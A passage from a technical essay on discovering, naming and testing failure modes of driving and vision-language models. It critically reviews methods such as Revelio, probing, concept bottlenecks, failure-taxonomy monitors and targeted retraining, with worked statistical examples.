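With the larger questioner, the failure rate on user interfaces more than doubled, although the skill's name and the model were the same. The model fails on half of the user-interface questions that this questioner learned to write. People who use the model would ask different ones, so it would be misleading to say that it fails on half of all questions about user interfaces. Revelio's failure rates also depend on which surroundings the simulator selects, but it selects them at random, not to cause errors.

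In *FuzzingRL*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2026) fixed the set of concepts in advance. They crossed 24 abilities, such as judging colour or reading text, with eight ways of making a question harder, such as rewording it or adding a misleading hint. Each question therefore belongs to one of 192 known pairs from the start. They also trained their question generator using the target model's errors. After four rounds of training, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-32B on the generated questions fell from 86.6% to 65.5%.

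They also handled doubtful answers more carefully. GPT-4o judged each answer five times, and a person judged the answer instead if GPT-4o's verdicts varied or it wasn't confident. This was worth doing because its verdicts matched people's 88% of the time when it was confident and only 61% when it wasn't.

### Changing one thing in a sentence

Changing one property of a question without changing the others is much harder than changing the weather in CARLA, where a tester can replace a clear sky with cloud without moving the barrier. Xu and colleagues give the example of a picture of a red apple and the question "What color is the apple?" One variant asks what colour the apple is *not*, and another asks whether it is red or green.

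The three questions about the apple aren't equally easy to get right by luck. Almost any colour is a correct answer to the negative question, so a model that mistakes the apple for a green one could say "blue" and be marked right. On the red-or-green question, a model that guesses will be right half the time. A lower failure rate on the negative question therefore doesn't show that the model handles negation well.

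Rewording a question without changing its meaning can still make it longer, use rarer words or make it less like the model's training text. Suppose a language model does worse on arithmetic problems with three steps than on those with two. The extra step may be the cause, but the three-step problems also contain more words and numbers. A tester could add an irrelevant sentence to the two-step problems to make them equally long, but that sentence might distract the model.

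Sometimes the language doesn't have enough examples. The Japanese verbs on which Zhang's networks made the most errors were also rare, so it was hard to tell whether the verbs' form or their rarity caused the errors. A tester could invent more verbs of that form, but errors on invented verbs would be weaker evidence about how the networks handle real Japanese.

Changing a picture can also change the correct answer to a question about it. Xu and colleagues use mirroring as a change that shouldn't affect the answer. That works for "How many apples are there?" but not for "What is on the left?", so the tester has to decide for each question which changes leave the answer the same.

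The best substitute for a simulator is probably comparing questions in matched sets. Xu and colleagues do something like this when they train their questioner. They keep the photograph and the ability fixed, vary the wording and the kind of difficulty, and compare the target's answers. To test a single concept such as negation, a tester could write each question in several ways with and without it, and give both versions the same number of answer options. Varying the wording would then serve the same purpose as random surroundings in CARLA, though the tester would still have to check that the questions in each pair were otherwise equally hard.

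## Whether the description names the cause

If Gemini 3 Flash usually answers wrongly when there is a distant barrier under cloud, it is natural to say that the barrier and the cloud make it fail. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The model fails most of the time when A and B are present.
2. People can name A and B and check for them.
3. Therefore A and B make the model fail.

Testing on new pictures can confirm the first statement, and choosing the vocabulary carefully ensures the second. The third doesn't follow from them, because it is about what the model would do with the same picture if A or B were missing. Chaudhary and colleagues accept this, writing that a failure mode by itself shows "which compositions are hard but not why".

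### How a harmless concept can reach the threshold

Suppose a model fails on 80% of street photographs taken at night and 10% of those taken during the day, whether or not the road is wet. In the tester's collection, 80% of the wet-road photographs happen to have been taken at night, compared with 20% of the dry-road ones. The model then fails on 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 10% = 66% of the wet-road photographs and 24% of the dry-road ones.

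"Wet road" passes a threshold of 60%, and it will pass again on more photographs from the same source. It is a sound predictor of failure, so a company could use it to decide when to distrust the model. But an engineer who retrains the model on photographs of wet roads in daylight will not fix the failures.

A generator removes much of this problem. Revelio sets whether the road is wet and randomises the surroundings, so wet roads can't become linked to another condition by accident. This makes its results better causal evidence than results from a photo collection. A generator doesn't separate properties that a single concept combines, such as light rain and morning, or properties that always occur together under the rules of the test.

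Most of the worst driving combinations for Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a distant obstacle and nothing close to the car. At least three descriptions fit those errors: the obstacle is far away, it takes up few pixels, or the correct answer is "slow down". A small obstacle alone in the lane 20 metres ahead fits all three, so more pictures like that wouldn't show which one is the cause. A fire engine across the lane at 20 metres would separate distance from size, because it is far away but large. Rewording the "slow down" option while keeping the same pictures would test the third description. The cause matters to a developer because a model that struggles with small objects may need sharper images, while a badly worded option only needs rewording.

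### Changing one concept and keeping the rest

An intervention changes one concept and keeps everything else the same. In a simulator, a tester can save a scene with a distant barrier under a cloudy sky, clear the sky without changing the street, barrier or camera, and run the model again.

Here is an invented result. In 20 such pairs, the model is wrong on 13 of the cloudy pictures and 5 of the clear ones. In eight pairs it gets one picture right and the other wrong, and the wrong one is always the cloudy one. If cloud made no difference, each of those eight pairs could have gone either way, and all eight would point in the same direction only about once in 128 tries. Two separate batches of 20 pictures with the same totals would be weaker evidence, because some of the difference could come from the streets. (The tester should also repeat each question, since a model may give different answers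 to the same picture.)

An intervention can't separate the effects of things it changes together. Clearing the sky probably also adds shadows and brightens the road, so the result would show that the weather setting matters, but not which part of it.

### What is it about Town02?

Chaudhary and colleagues ranked the concepts by failure rate for six model settings, and Town02 was among the five worst for all of them. It came first for Sonnet and for Gemini at medium and high thinking, second for Gemini at minimal thinking, fourth for Qwen and fifth for Claude Haiku 4.5. (Haiku's ranking means little, because its failure rate was at least 80% for most concepts.)

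The researchers suggest that the town's visual style pushes Gemini towards "continue", and that a conspicuous object, such as a distant container, overrides this.

Their own lists of failures count against the second half of that explanation, because they include two cases where a distant container didn't prevent errors. At low thinking, one of the five worst combinations that beam search found for Gemini is a distant container in Town02 with a green light. At medium thinking, the first entry in the list from random search is a scene in Town02 with a distant container, nearby debris and cloud.

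The first half would be easy to check. If the town makes Gemini more likely to answer "continue", then most of its wrong answers there should be "continue". The researchers must already have those answers, but the paper doesn't report how many were "continue".

Other properties of the town could be responsible. CARLA's Town02 is compact, so perhaps its straight stretches are short and debris 20 metres ahead is more often close to a bend or a junction. In that case, the errors should cluster at particular places on the map. If the style of the buildings is the cause, the errors should be spread more evenly. To distinguish between these explanations, the tester would have to stay in Town02 and place the car at different points, because rendering the same scenes in Town01 changes both the bends and the buildings.

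### Did the model miss the hazard or choose the wrong action?

A model that advises driving on towards debris may have missed it, or recognised it and still chosen the wrong action. Chaudhary and colleagues try to distinguish these cases with a recognition rate and a conditional failure rate for each concept.

The recognition test adds true-or-false statements to the prompt, before the driving question. Each concept in the scene gets a pair, such as "A cyclist is directly ahead of ego" and "No cyclist is directly ahead of ego". The recognition rate *R*(*c*) is the share of a concept's statements that the model labels correctly, so guessing would give 50%. The conditional failure rate *F*(*c*) is the concept's average failure rate in the guided searches.

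When *F* is high, they call the problem a reasoning failure if *R* is at least 70%, a recognition failure if *R* is at most 30%, and mixed if *R* is in between. The table shows their results for Gemini at medium thinking.

| Concept | Recognition rate | Failure rate | Label in the paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Container near | 97.6% | 27.0% | reasoning |
| At an intersection | 20.9% | 27.0% | recognition |
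| Wet road | 100% | 25.5% | reasoning |
| Barrier far | 38.5% | 24.5% | mixed |
| Debris far | 53.0% | 24.4% | mixed |
| Green light | 94.7% | 22.4% | reasoning |
| Emergency vehicle | 65.7% | 18.6% | mixed |
| Cone | 50.8% | 17.3% | mixed |
| Container far | 92.6% | 15.6% | mixed |
| Cyclist | 85.4% | 14.6% | mixed |

The last two labels don't follow the stated cut-offs, because both recognition rates are well above 70%. The equivalent table for kitchens has a fourth label, "Low-F", for concepts with failure rates of 16.2% or less. That label would suit the distant container and the cyclist, so perhaps the driving table should have used it too.

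The table is also supposed to list the ten concepts with the highest failure rates, but it leaves out Town02 and cloud, which both had rates of about 33% and met the minimum of ten combinations. Gemini was wrong on about 20% of all the pictures in these searches, so the last four concepts in the table had lower failure rates than the average scene. There is little reason to look for how a cyclist causes failures if scenes with cyclists failed less often than the rest.

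Comparing the first two rows is more informative. Gemini got 2.4% of the statements about near containers wrong. It judged two statements per picture, so it was wrong about the container in at most 4.8% of the pictures, but it chose the wrong action in 27.0%. If both figures hold for the same pictures, Gemini usually recognised the container in the pictures where it chose the wrong action.

Even so, "reasoning failure" may be the wrong name for an error in perceiving position. A model can correctly report that a container is present and still misjudge where it is, as Qwen did when it placed a dumpster on the sidewalk.

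The mixed cases are harder to interpret. For distant debris, the wrong actions could all come from pictures in which Gemini missed the debris, or all from pictures in which it recognised the debris. Chaudhary and colleagues say there are some of each, but they can't show this from two averages. They would need to count how often the wrong action and a wrong answer about the debris occurred on the same picture.

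The statements cover only concepts that the scene contains, so any statement that something is there is true. A model that agreed with every such statement and rejected every denial would score 100% without looking at the picture. Gemini clearly didn't do this for intersections or distant barriers. Haiku had high recognition rates almost throughout, and the researchers conclude that it recognises hazards and still chooses badly, but it may just tend to agree that things are there. Adding statements about things that aren't in the scene would show whether it does.

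The statements also change the task, because they name the hazards just before the model chooses an action, and the model answers everything in one reply. A driving system wouldn't get such a list. The recognition rate therefore describes Gemini's behaviour under the longer prompt, while the searches found the failures under the plain one.

### Information that a model has but doesn't use

Researchers with access to a model's internals can test what it recognises without relying on its answers. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) did this with five small models, one of them in two versions, in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*. They used CARLA to make sets of images that differ in one property, such as which of a truck's blinkers is on. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict that property from the model's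 internal activations.

If the probe succeeds and the model answers wrongly, they call it a cognitive failure, because the information was there and the model didn't use it. If the probe fails too, they call it a perceptual failure. The table gives some of their results for objects five metres away. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Question | Model | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
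| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which blinker is on? | InternVL3.5 | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| Which blinker is on? | Qwen3-VL (2 billion parameters) | 100% | 99.9% |
| Which way is the bicycle moving? | Ovis2.5 | 49.0% | 84.0% |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | Qwen3-VL (2 billion parameters) | 45.0% | 60.5% |

InternVL3.5's failure on blinkers is clearly cognitive. The pictures can't be the cause, since Qwen3-VL got them all right. InternVL3.5's accuracy was exactly 50% on a balanced test, which suggests that it may have given the same answer every time. The failure on the pedestrian question looks more perceptual.

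These pictures are better evidence than Revelio's recognition rates because each scene appears with the property in both states, so a model can't do well by always agreeing. Theodoridis and colleagues also tested most of the probes in a CARLA town they hadn't used for training, so those probes couldn't rely on the look of one map.

A successful probe shows that the information is in the model, but the model may never use it. To test this, the researchers asked each model to describe a picture while they shifted its internal numbers in the direction that the probe associated with, for example, "no pedestrian". The description usually changed to match and stayed accurate otherwise. For the presence of a pedestrian, this worked in at least 94% of the usable cases for every model. The researchers tried five strengths on each picture and counted a success if any worked, which is a generous criterion.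 With DriveFusionQA, a model trained for driving, changing the number of pedestrians worked in only 3 of 38 cases, although a probe could read that number with 82.2% accuracy.

When the researchers left the possible answers out of the prompt and instead compared the probabilities that Qwen3-VL gave to "left" and "right", its accuracy on blinkers fell from 100% to 52% on the same pictures. A tester who had used only this method would have listed "truck with its blinker on" as a failure mode, although the cause was how the question was asked. This strengthens the doubts about Revelio's answer options.

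Distance mattered too. At 20 metres, probes could still detect a traffic barrel almost perfectly, but they could hardly identify which blinker was on. If larger models behave similarly, they should have enough information to detect a barrel-sized obstacle at Revelio's "far" distance. That assumption is very uncertain, because the probed models all have fewer than four billion parameters and outsiders can't run probes on Gemini or Claude. A linear probe can also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

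### When the model learns the wrong connection

A driving model may have learned to rely on something that usually accompanies the thing it should rely on. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, found an example in GTRS, a model that scores a car's possible paths on criteria such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits another model's internal numbers into features that people can often interpret. Several features responded to a car ahead.

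Motzkus and Bernhard then replaced one feature at a time with its average value and measured how the scores changed. The "car ahead" features influenced the collision scores, as they should, but also the traffic-light score. They think this is because drivers often close up behind another car at traffic lights, so the model learned to connect the two.

A concept that is only correlated with the right score can still be a cause of the model's score. A car ahead doesn't make it legal or illegal to drive on, but it is one of the causes of the score the model gives. If the model misjudges a traffic light because there is no car in front, then "no car ahead" correctly names a cause of the error. A developer looking for the cause of an error wants to know what the model relies on, even when it shouldn't.

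In the same study, the researchers improved GTRS's driving by switching off three features, but they don't say what those features represent in a scene. Adding the autoencoder had lowered the model's overall driving score from 0.524 to 0.496, and switching off the features raised it to 0.593. The car kept to the drivable area more often and caused fewer collisions, though its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The researchers chose one feature because it lowered several scores, and the other two because they behaved similarly. Without a description of the features, they couldn't tell a driver when to expect the behaviour they had changed.

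The gain is less certain than it looks because the paper reports no comparison with switching off three other features, and one of the other autoencoders tested scored 0.552 with nothing switched off.

### Models that have to decide through named concepts

Another approach is to build a model that must base its decisions on concepts people can read. In a concept bottleneck model, one part predicts concepts from the picture, such as "asymmetry" and "dark skin" for a photograph of a skin lesion. A second part uses those predictions alone to choose a label, such as "melanoma". *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses such models to find groups of related errors and explain them.

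Some methods take their descriptions from an outside model, such as an image tagger or a caption writer. One objection is that the outside model can describe what the pictures have in common, but its descriptions aren't based on how the tested model reached its answers, and it may add its own biases. Part of this objection also applies to Revelio. People write its concepts, but its search does not show that Gemini uses the concept "cloud" to reach its answers.

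In a concept bottleneck model, a tester can intervene on a concept directly by overwriting its predicted value and seeing what happens to the label. Konforti and colleagues use this to score how strongly each concept affects a wrong answer:

*T* = (1 − *c*) × *D*(*y*<sub>0</sub>, *y*) + *c* × *D*(*y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*).

Here *c* is the model's probability that the concept is present, and *y* is its original set of label probabilities. *y*<sub>0</sub> and *y*<sub>1</sub> are the label probabilities with the concept set to absent and present, respectively, and *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far each is from *y*. The method averages this score over the errors for each label, keeps the concepts with the highest averages, and groups the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts. It then describes each group by the concepts that most strongly determine which errors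 belong to it.

One weakness of the score is that it favours concepts with uncertain predictions and can rank a confident mistake far below them. Suppose the model wrongly assigns 99% probability to a lesion being asymmetric. Setting the concept to "present" changes the label very little. Setting it to "absent" changes the label by a distance of, say, 2, but the formula gives that change only 1% of the weight, so the score is about 0.02. An uncertain concept, with *c* = 0.5 and a distance of 0.5 either way, scores 0.5.

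Where the true concepts have been recorded, a more direct test is to replace the predicted values with the true ones. If the label becomes correct, a mispredicted concept caused the error. If the label is still wrong, the fault is in the second part of the model, perhaps because the training data had few examples with that combination of concepts. Because the second part can produce a wrong label even from correct concepts, Konforti and colleagues, who concentrate on mispredicted concepts, go too far when they say at one point that systematic errors "must originate" there. Fixing a mispredicted concept requires better recognition of asymmetry, while fixing the second part requires more examples of the rare combination.

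Even with a concept bottleneck, the named concept may only be correlated with what the model detects. The part that predicts "dark skin" could be responding to dim lighting, and the bottleneck would still pass on its output as "dark skin". The method also requires a model with this structure, which general-purpose models such as Gemini and Claude don't have.

### Keeping the cause and changing the rest

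A developer who has repaired a fault wants to test the repair on more scenes than the one that revealed it. The new scenes must reproduce the fault's cause, which is harder than reproducing the same kind of accident. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) try to generate such scenes for Autoware, a complete driving system that they run in CARLA.

In one case, the car collides with something that gets in its way. A language model given only the label "collision" and asked for variations produced a scene in which the car ran a red light. That was a real failure, but it couldn't be used to test whether a repair had fixed the original fault. Even a second collision might have had a different cause.

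Their method works as follows:

1. A language model reads the record of the original failure and proposes a cause, including how sure it is.
2. The software turns this into a pattern that lists the things involved, how they interact, what goes wrong and what every new scene must keep. For the collision, the new scenes must keep an obstacle near the car's route.
3. The language model suggests changes to everything else, such as the weather or the destination.
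4. Fixed rules turn each suggestion into a scene that the simulator can run.
5. People compare the recording of the new run with the pattern and decide whether the same cause was at work.

Cao and colleagues compared this method with a language model given the same original failures and number of attempts but not the pattern. With the pattern, the share of new scenes that fully reproduced the original cause was 6.7 percentage points higher. This is weak evidence, because a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the methods were equally good (*p* = 0.104). The improvement was 10.6 points (*p* = 0.011) when they included borderline cases, where the critical interaction was still there but the visible failure was weaker.

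The reviewers judge each new scene against a cause that a language model proposed. If that proposal is wrong, the new scenes may preserve something irrelevant to the failure. The method has some protection against this because the software revises the explanation when a new run contradicts it.

A tester can also keep the supposed cause and vary the rest, which is the reverse of the intervention on the cloudy sky. If the car still crashes in rain, in sunshine and on the way to other destinations, then what the scenes have in common is probably enough to cause the crash. Revelio's retest on new pictures gives the same kind of evidence about a combination of concepts. Neither test shows that every part is necessary. To find out whether the obstacle is necessary, a tester has to remove it and see whether the car still crashes.

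## What the descriptions are used for and what they miss

Engineers at Motional, a company that develops driverless taxis, ran a removal test of this kind with a traffic cone. Their car kept stopping near the cone, and the safety driver, who sits at the wheel to take over if needed, assumed the cone was the reason. When the engineers removed the cone, the car still stopped. The planner (the network that chooses the car's path) was reacting to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there (Tomov, 2026, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*).

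The description "cone ahead" would have passed every retest that left the cone in place. A driver who believed it would have watched for cones and been surprised when the car failed on an empty road.

### Helping people predict errors

The researchers learned about the imaginary vehicle from CW-Net, a module that MIT and Motional built into the planner. CW-Net turns the planner's internal numbers into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner has to use those concepts to choose a path. CW-Net works like a concept bottleneck added to an existing network. A display shows the active concepts while the car drives.

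The display also changed how the driver behaved around a cyclist. The car consistently stopped for the cyclist, so the driver assumed the planner had reacted. According to MIT's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and the car stopped only because its emergency braking took over. The driver became more cautious after noticing that the planner was not responding to the cyclist.

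These tests are closer to case studies than to a controlled experiment. In an early version of the work, Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) describe three situations, and Tomov notes that the team used an older experimental planner with known gaps. The team also ran an online study with 120 people. Participants who saw the concepts agreed less with a wrong explanation of the car's behaviour, rating it 3.37 on average, compared with 5.46 for the others. MIT reports that the concepts also helped people predict what the car would do, which matters more for safety.

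The planner uses CW-Net's concepts, but they can still be wrong about the road. In the early version, the part that assigns concepts had an F1 score of only 0.31, so it often disagreed with the labels. With the cone, the false concept was useful because it revealed what the planner was reacting to. A failure mode such as "far barrier under cloud" instead describes the road, and a driver can learn it before setting off. The CW-Net tests don't show whether such advance warnings help.

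Johnson and colleagues came closer to testing that in 2023. They showed 15 participants 40 groups of photographs produced by two slice-finding programs and asked them where an object detector does badly. The groups helped somewhat, compared with a simple baseline. But a participant's hypothesis is correct only if the detector also does worse on other photographs that fit it. Since participants often described the same group differently, some would probably have distrusted the detector in the wrong conditions.

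### Raising an alarm in time

Software can also use descriptions of failures. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, gave a list of failure modes to a monitor, a second system that watches for danger. They built the list from recordings of failures:

1. Software picks out frames before and after the failure that differ noticeably from each other.
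2. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks at the frames and writes a likely cause.
3. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, sorts the causes into named groups several times, using differently worded prompts, and merges the results into one list.

For an indoor robot, the list included thin protruding objects, featureless surfaces and misjudged narrow gaps. For driving, Gupta and colleagues used 1,500 dashcam videos of collisions and near misses. The videos all came from cars with human drivers, because no public collection of failures by autonomous cars was available.

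The monitor is a vision-language model that takes recent frames as input and predicts whether an accident is likely. The table compares its F1 scores, in percent, with and without the list.

| Test | Without the list | With the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car videos from the same collection | 54.1 | 71.4 |
| Car videos from another collection | 69.6 | 77.9 |
| Robot in the same building | 67.4 | 77.2 |
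| Robot in another building | 40.5 | 50.0 |

The list helped in every test. In the unfamiliar building, the monitor also did much better than a classifier trained on the robot's earlier collisions, which scored 22.4. But most of that advantage comes from the general-purpose model, since the monitor scored 40.5 without the list.

Warnings also came earlier, on average 0.61 seconds before the accident instead of 0.47 for cars, and 1.21 seconds instead of 0.76 for the robot. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers 8.5 metres in 0.61 seconds, but it needs about 12 metres to stop on a dry road. An alarm at that point would make many crashes less severe without preventing them. The F1 scores also don't show how many of the monitor's errors were false alarms, which matter a lot if each one makes a car brake.

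The monitor may not have needed this particular list. Gupta and colleagues note that their driving categories closely match an earlier list of accident types from the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center. Testing the monitor with that list would show whether discovering the categories from videos added anything. Like crash reports, the recordings contain only failures, so they can't be used to calculate failure rates for the categories.

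### Repairing a model without breaking it elsewhere

Gupta and colleagues also used their list to decide where the indoor robot needed more practice. They collected 40,000 extra training samples in places with features such as bare walls and thin objects, and the robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples spread evenly through the environment reduced the rate only to 34%.

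This is good evidence that targeted data works better than untargeted data, but weaker evidence that the descriptions help. The simulator records where the robot crashed, so a developer could have collected more data around those spots without describing what they had in common, just as Bissoto and colleagues retrained a medical model using only group labels.

Descriptions are more useful when someone has to order new data. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CorrectAD*, automated that process for planners tested on nuScenes, a collection of street recordings. A failure here is a planned path that would hit something within the next few seconds. The repair works as follows:

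1. A vision-language model decides whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused the failure.
2. It then writes a more specific cause, such as an overcast sky that makes road markings hard to see.
3. A language model turns this into a request for data, such as dim scenes with unclear markings.
4. The software finds existing scenes that fit the request and gives their captions and layouts to a video generator.
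5. The planner trains on the old recordings and the new videos, and the process starts again.

The table shows how often the planned paths of UniAD, one of the planners, would have caused a collision.

| Extra training data | Collision rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.31% |
| Random copies of existing scenes | 0.35% |
| Generated videos without the failure analysis | 0.31% |
| Failure analysis without generated videos | 0.29% |
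| Both | 0.19% |

Neither component did much alone, but together they cut the rate by 39%. With another planner, VAD, the rate fell only from 0.22% to 0.20%, so the benefit depends heavily on the model.

Ma and colleagues also counted failures scene by scene. UniAD went from 22 failures to 14 over three rounds, a 36% drop, and 4 of the 14 were new in the last round. They describe this as resolving 62.5% of the errors, but that figure doesn't follow from their counts. It appears to be the share that the last round left unresolved, since 10 of the 16 failures present after the second round remained after the third.

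The repair doesn't seem to have damaged the planner's other abilities. UniAD's average distance from the human driver's path fell slightly, from 1.03 to 0.98 metres. In a separate test with a third planner, the score for progress along the route rose from 79.0 to 79.3 and the comfort score stayed at 100, so that planner didn't become safer by staying still. However, the repair process looks only for collisions, so it would find nothing to repair in a planner that often breaks traffic rules without hitting anything.

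An older experiment shows why testers should search the whole vocabulary again after a repair. In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) looked for gender bias and poor image quality in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator. Each prompt combined one of three adjectives, one of three professions and one of three places, giving 27 combinations. After finding the worst combination, they trained the generator further on equal numbers of pictures of men and women.

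The ratio of pictures of men to pictures of women fell from 1.65 to 1.16, or from about 62% men to 54%. The share of pictures in which people couldn't easily tell the person's gender also fell, by 43%. But the main failure changed from a distinctive artist in a research center to a distinctive scientist in a corporate office. The main weakness of BART, a program that summarises text, also changed after retraining, from text with a word deleted to text with a word repeated.

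A move like this can happen without a side effect, because some combination is always the worst and repairing it makes another one the worst even if nothing else has changed. To find out whether the repair did harm, a tester has to compare the second combination's failure rate before and after the repair. Sagar and colleagues warn that reducing one failure can increase another, and their results for AlexNet, an old image classifier, are consistent with that. AlexNet had so many weaknesses that retraining it on the worst one didn't reliably improve it overall.

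The method lets a person choose which failures to repair. If a car's detector fails equally in snow and rain but the car will operate in a tropical city, the developer can ignore the failures in snow. The developer needs a description of the failures to make this choice.

### What a fixed vocabulary can't express

A search can find only conditions that are in its vocabulary. Sagar and colleagues accept this limit as part of any audit, because the person running it has to start with some idea of what to vary. In their example, an engineer testing software that detects parked aircraft from above might vary the darkness and the viewing angle. If the software misses aircraft with snow on their wings, no combination of darkness and angle will reveal that.

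Building the list from past failures helps, but rare causes can be missing from those too. Ma and colleagues derived their categories from 27 failures that experts had explained. A cause behind 5% of all failures would have about a one-in-four chance of being absent from 27 randomly chosen cases (0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25).

Other failures depend on how particular objects relate to each other. Suppose two pictures both contain a child, an adult and a large container, which partly hides the adult in one picture and the child in the other. If the vocabulary consists of separate tags, both pictures match "child, adult, container, partly hidden". Now suppose the child is the hidden one in a fifth of the matching pictures, and a model fails on 90% of those and 10% of the rest. The failure rate for the combination is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, so a 60% threshold would miss the model's serious weakness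 on pictures with a partly hidden child.

*GH-ESD* raises this objection to methods that treat tags as independent. It instead scores inputs against whole descriptions, which can specify which object is behind another. This moves some of the difficulty to scoring, because software has to recognise the relation as well as the objects. Software is much better at finding a child and a container in a photograph than at judging their relative positions.

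Adding relations to a vocabulary like Revelio's would also make the search much harder. Its driving list has 12 kinds of object, so the single relation "partly hidden behind" would add 12 × 11 = 132 concepts, one for each ordered pair. The vocabulary would grow from 30 entries to 162, and the number of possible pairs from 435 to 13,041. A search limited to 200 combinations would leave nearly all of them untested.

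Some differences between inputs, such as a slight change in an X-ray's signal, have no ordinary name. Measurements can help describe them, but only if someone thinks to measure the relevant property. Sagar and colleagues tested image classifiers on pictures that they had rotated, darkened and changed in colour saturation, using five levels of each change. Everyday language has no word for a particular combination of these levels, but another tester can reproduce it exactly.

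In the same study, training a classifier against tiny adversarial changes made it more reliable on slightly altered pictures, but it still failed on strongly altered ones. So a developer who protects a model against changes too small to see can't assume it will handle a tilted, dark photograph.

### Grouping the errors before naming them

Methods that start from the errors don't need anyone to list the right conditions in advance. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) places images in a mathematical space shared with text and looks for groups in which a model makes many errors. It then searches for a phrase that lies close to each group. If a model fails on aircraft with snowy wings, those images can form a group even if nobody had thought of snow.

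This is an advantage over Revelio, and it lets such methods reveal unexpected weaknesses. However, the naming step can go wrong. Rezaei and colleagues object that the descriptions often don't fit the pictures, citing a group of salamanders labeled "bullet wound". The naming step always picks the closest available phrase, even when no phrase is close. PRIME avoids this by starting with tags, so every picture in a group has the tags in the group's description, unless the tagger made a mistake.

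The salamander group may still be a genuine weakness. A bad label on a real group takes effort to correct, but it is easier to correct than a missing group, because a person can look at the pictures and write a better label.

Labels can also be accurate but too vague to help. Gupta and colleagues compared their method with an older program that groups texts by topic. A language model given written explanations of 100 robot failures in a simulated kitchen named the older program's four groups "Robot planning failures", "Robot task failures", "Robot action errors" and "Flawed robot plans". Nobody could use these names to decide which kitchen to test next. Another language model still gave the list 0.875 out of 1 for its match with eight categories written by experts, compared with 0.958 for the new method. The high score for vague labels suggests that the scoring was too generous.

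The two approaches can work together. A tester could group the errors first, have people describe what each group shares, and add those descriptions to a vocabulary. A generator could then produce new pictures from each description, and running the model on them would show whether the description predicts errors. For example, "snowy aircraft" would pass this test if the model fails on new pictures of aircraft in snow. "Bullet wound" would be no use for testing errors on salamanders, because the generator would not produce salamanders from it.

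### Vocabularies written by language models

A language model could do much of the manual work that Revelio's vocabulary required, but the results depend on how narrow its concepts are. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o three groups of keywords from their experts' explanations, it named them "Foreground", "Background" and "Weather". Their software later chose the same category as the experts about 92% of the time, but agreement is easy with categories this broad. A developer couldn't tell from "Background" alone what to photograph, so the system has to write a more specific cause afterwards.

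A model that proposes concepts from observed failures can also describe those failures incorrectly. In the robot study, Gemini's explanations agreed with the experts' in 76% of the simulated failures but only 57% of the real ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that such models can give plausible but incorrect explanations.

If the language model only suggests entries for a vocabulary, a wrong suggestion wastes a few test pictures, and the developer will see from the failure rate that it was wrong. But if the developer goes straight from the explanation to a repair, they will choose training data based on the mistake. Good suggestions could also save later testers some work. Sagar and colleagues hope that testers will eventually be able to reuse concepts that prove useful for one kind of task when they test similar ones.

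People would still have to review the suggestions, so a language model changes the manual work more than it removes it.

### When the list comes back empty

If a search finds no failure modes, the model may be reliable, or the search may have missed them, as one of Revelio's kitchen searches on Gemini apparently did.

Random testing can put an upper bound on the share of combinations that are failure modes. Suppose a tester draws 200 valid driving combinations at random, each equally likely, and none is a failure mode. Even if five pictures are always enough to recognise a failure mode, up to 1.5% of valid combinations, or about a million of the roughly 66 million in Revelio, could still be failure modes at 95% confidence. A guided search is better at finding failures but can't provide this bound, because it doesn't sample the combinations evenly.

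Testing every combination a thousand times could still produce an empty list of failure modes if the threshold is too high or the vocabulary omits the condition that causes the failures.

What counts as a failure matters just as much. Motional's car would have passed a test that counted only collisions with the cyclist as failures, because its emergency braking stopped it each time. A test of the planner alone would probably have listed "cyclist ahead" as a failure mode.
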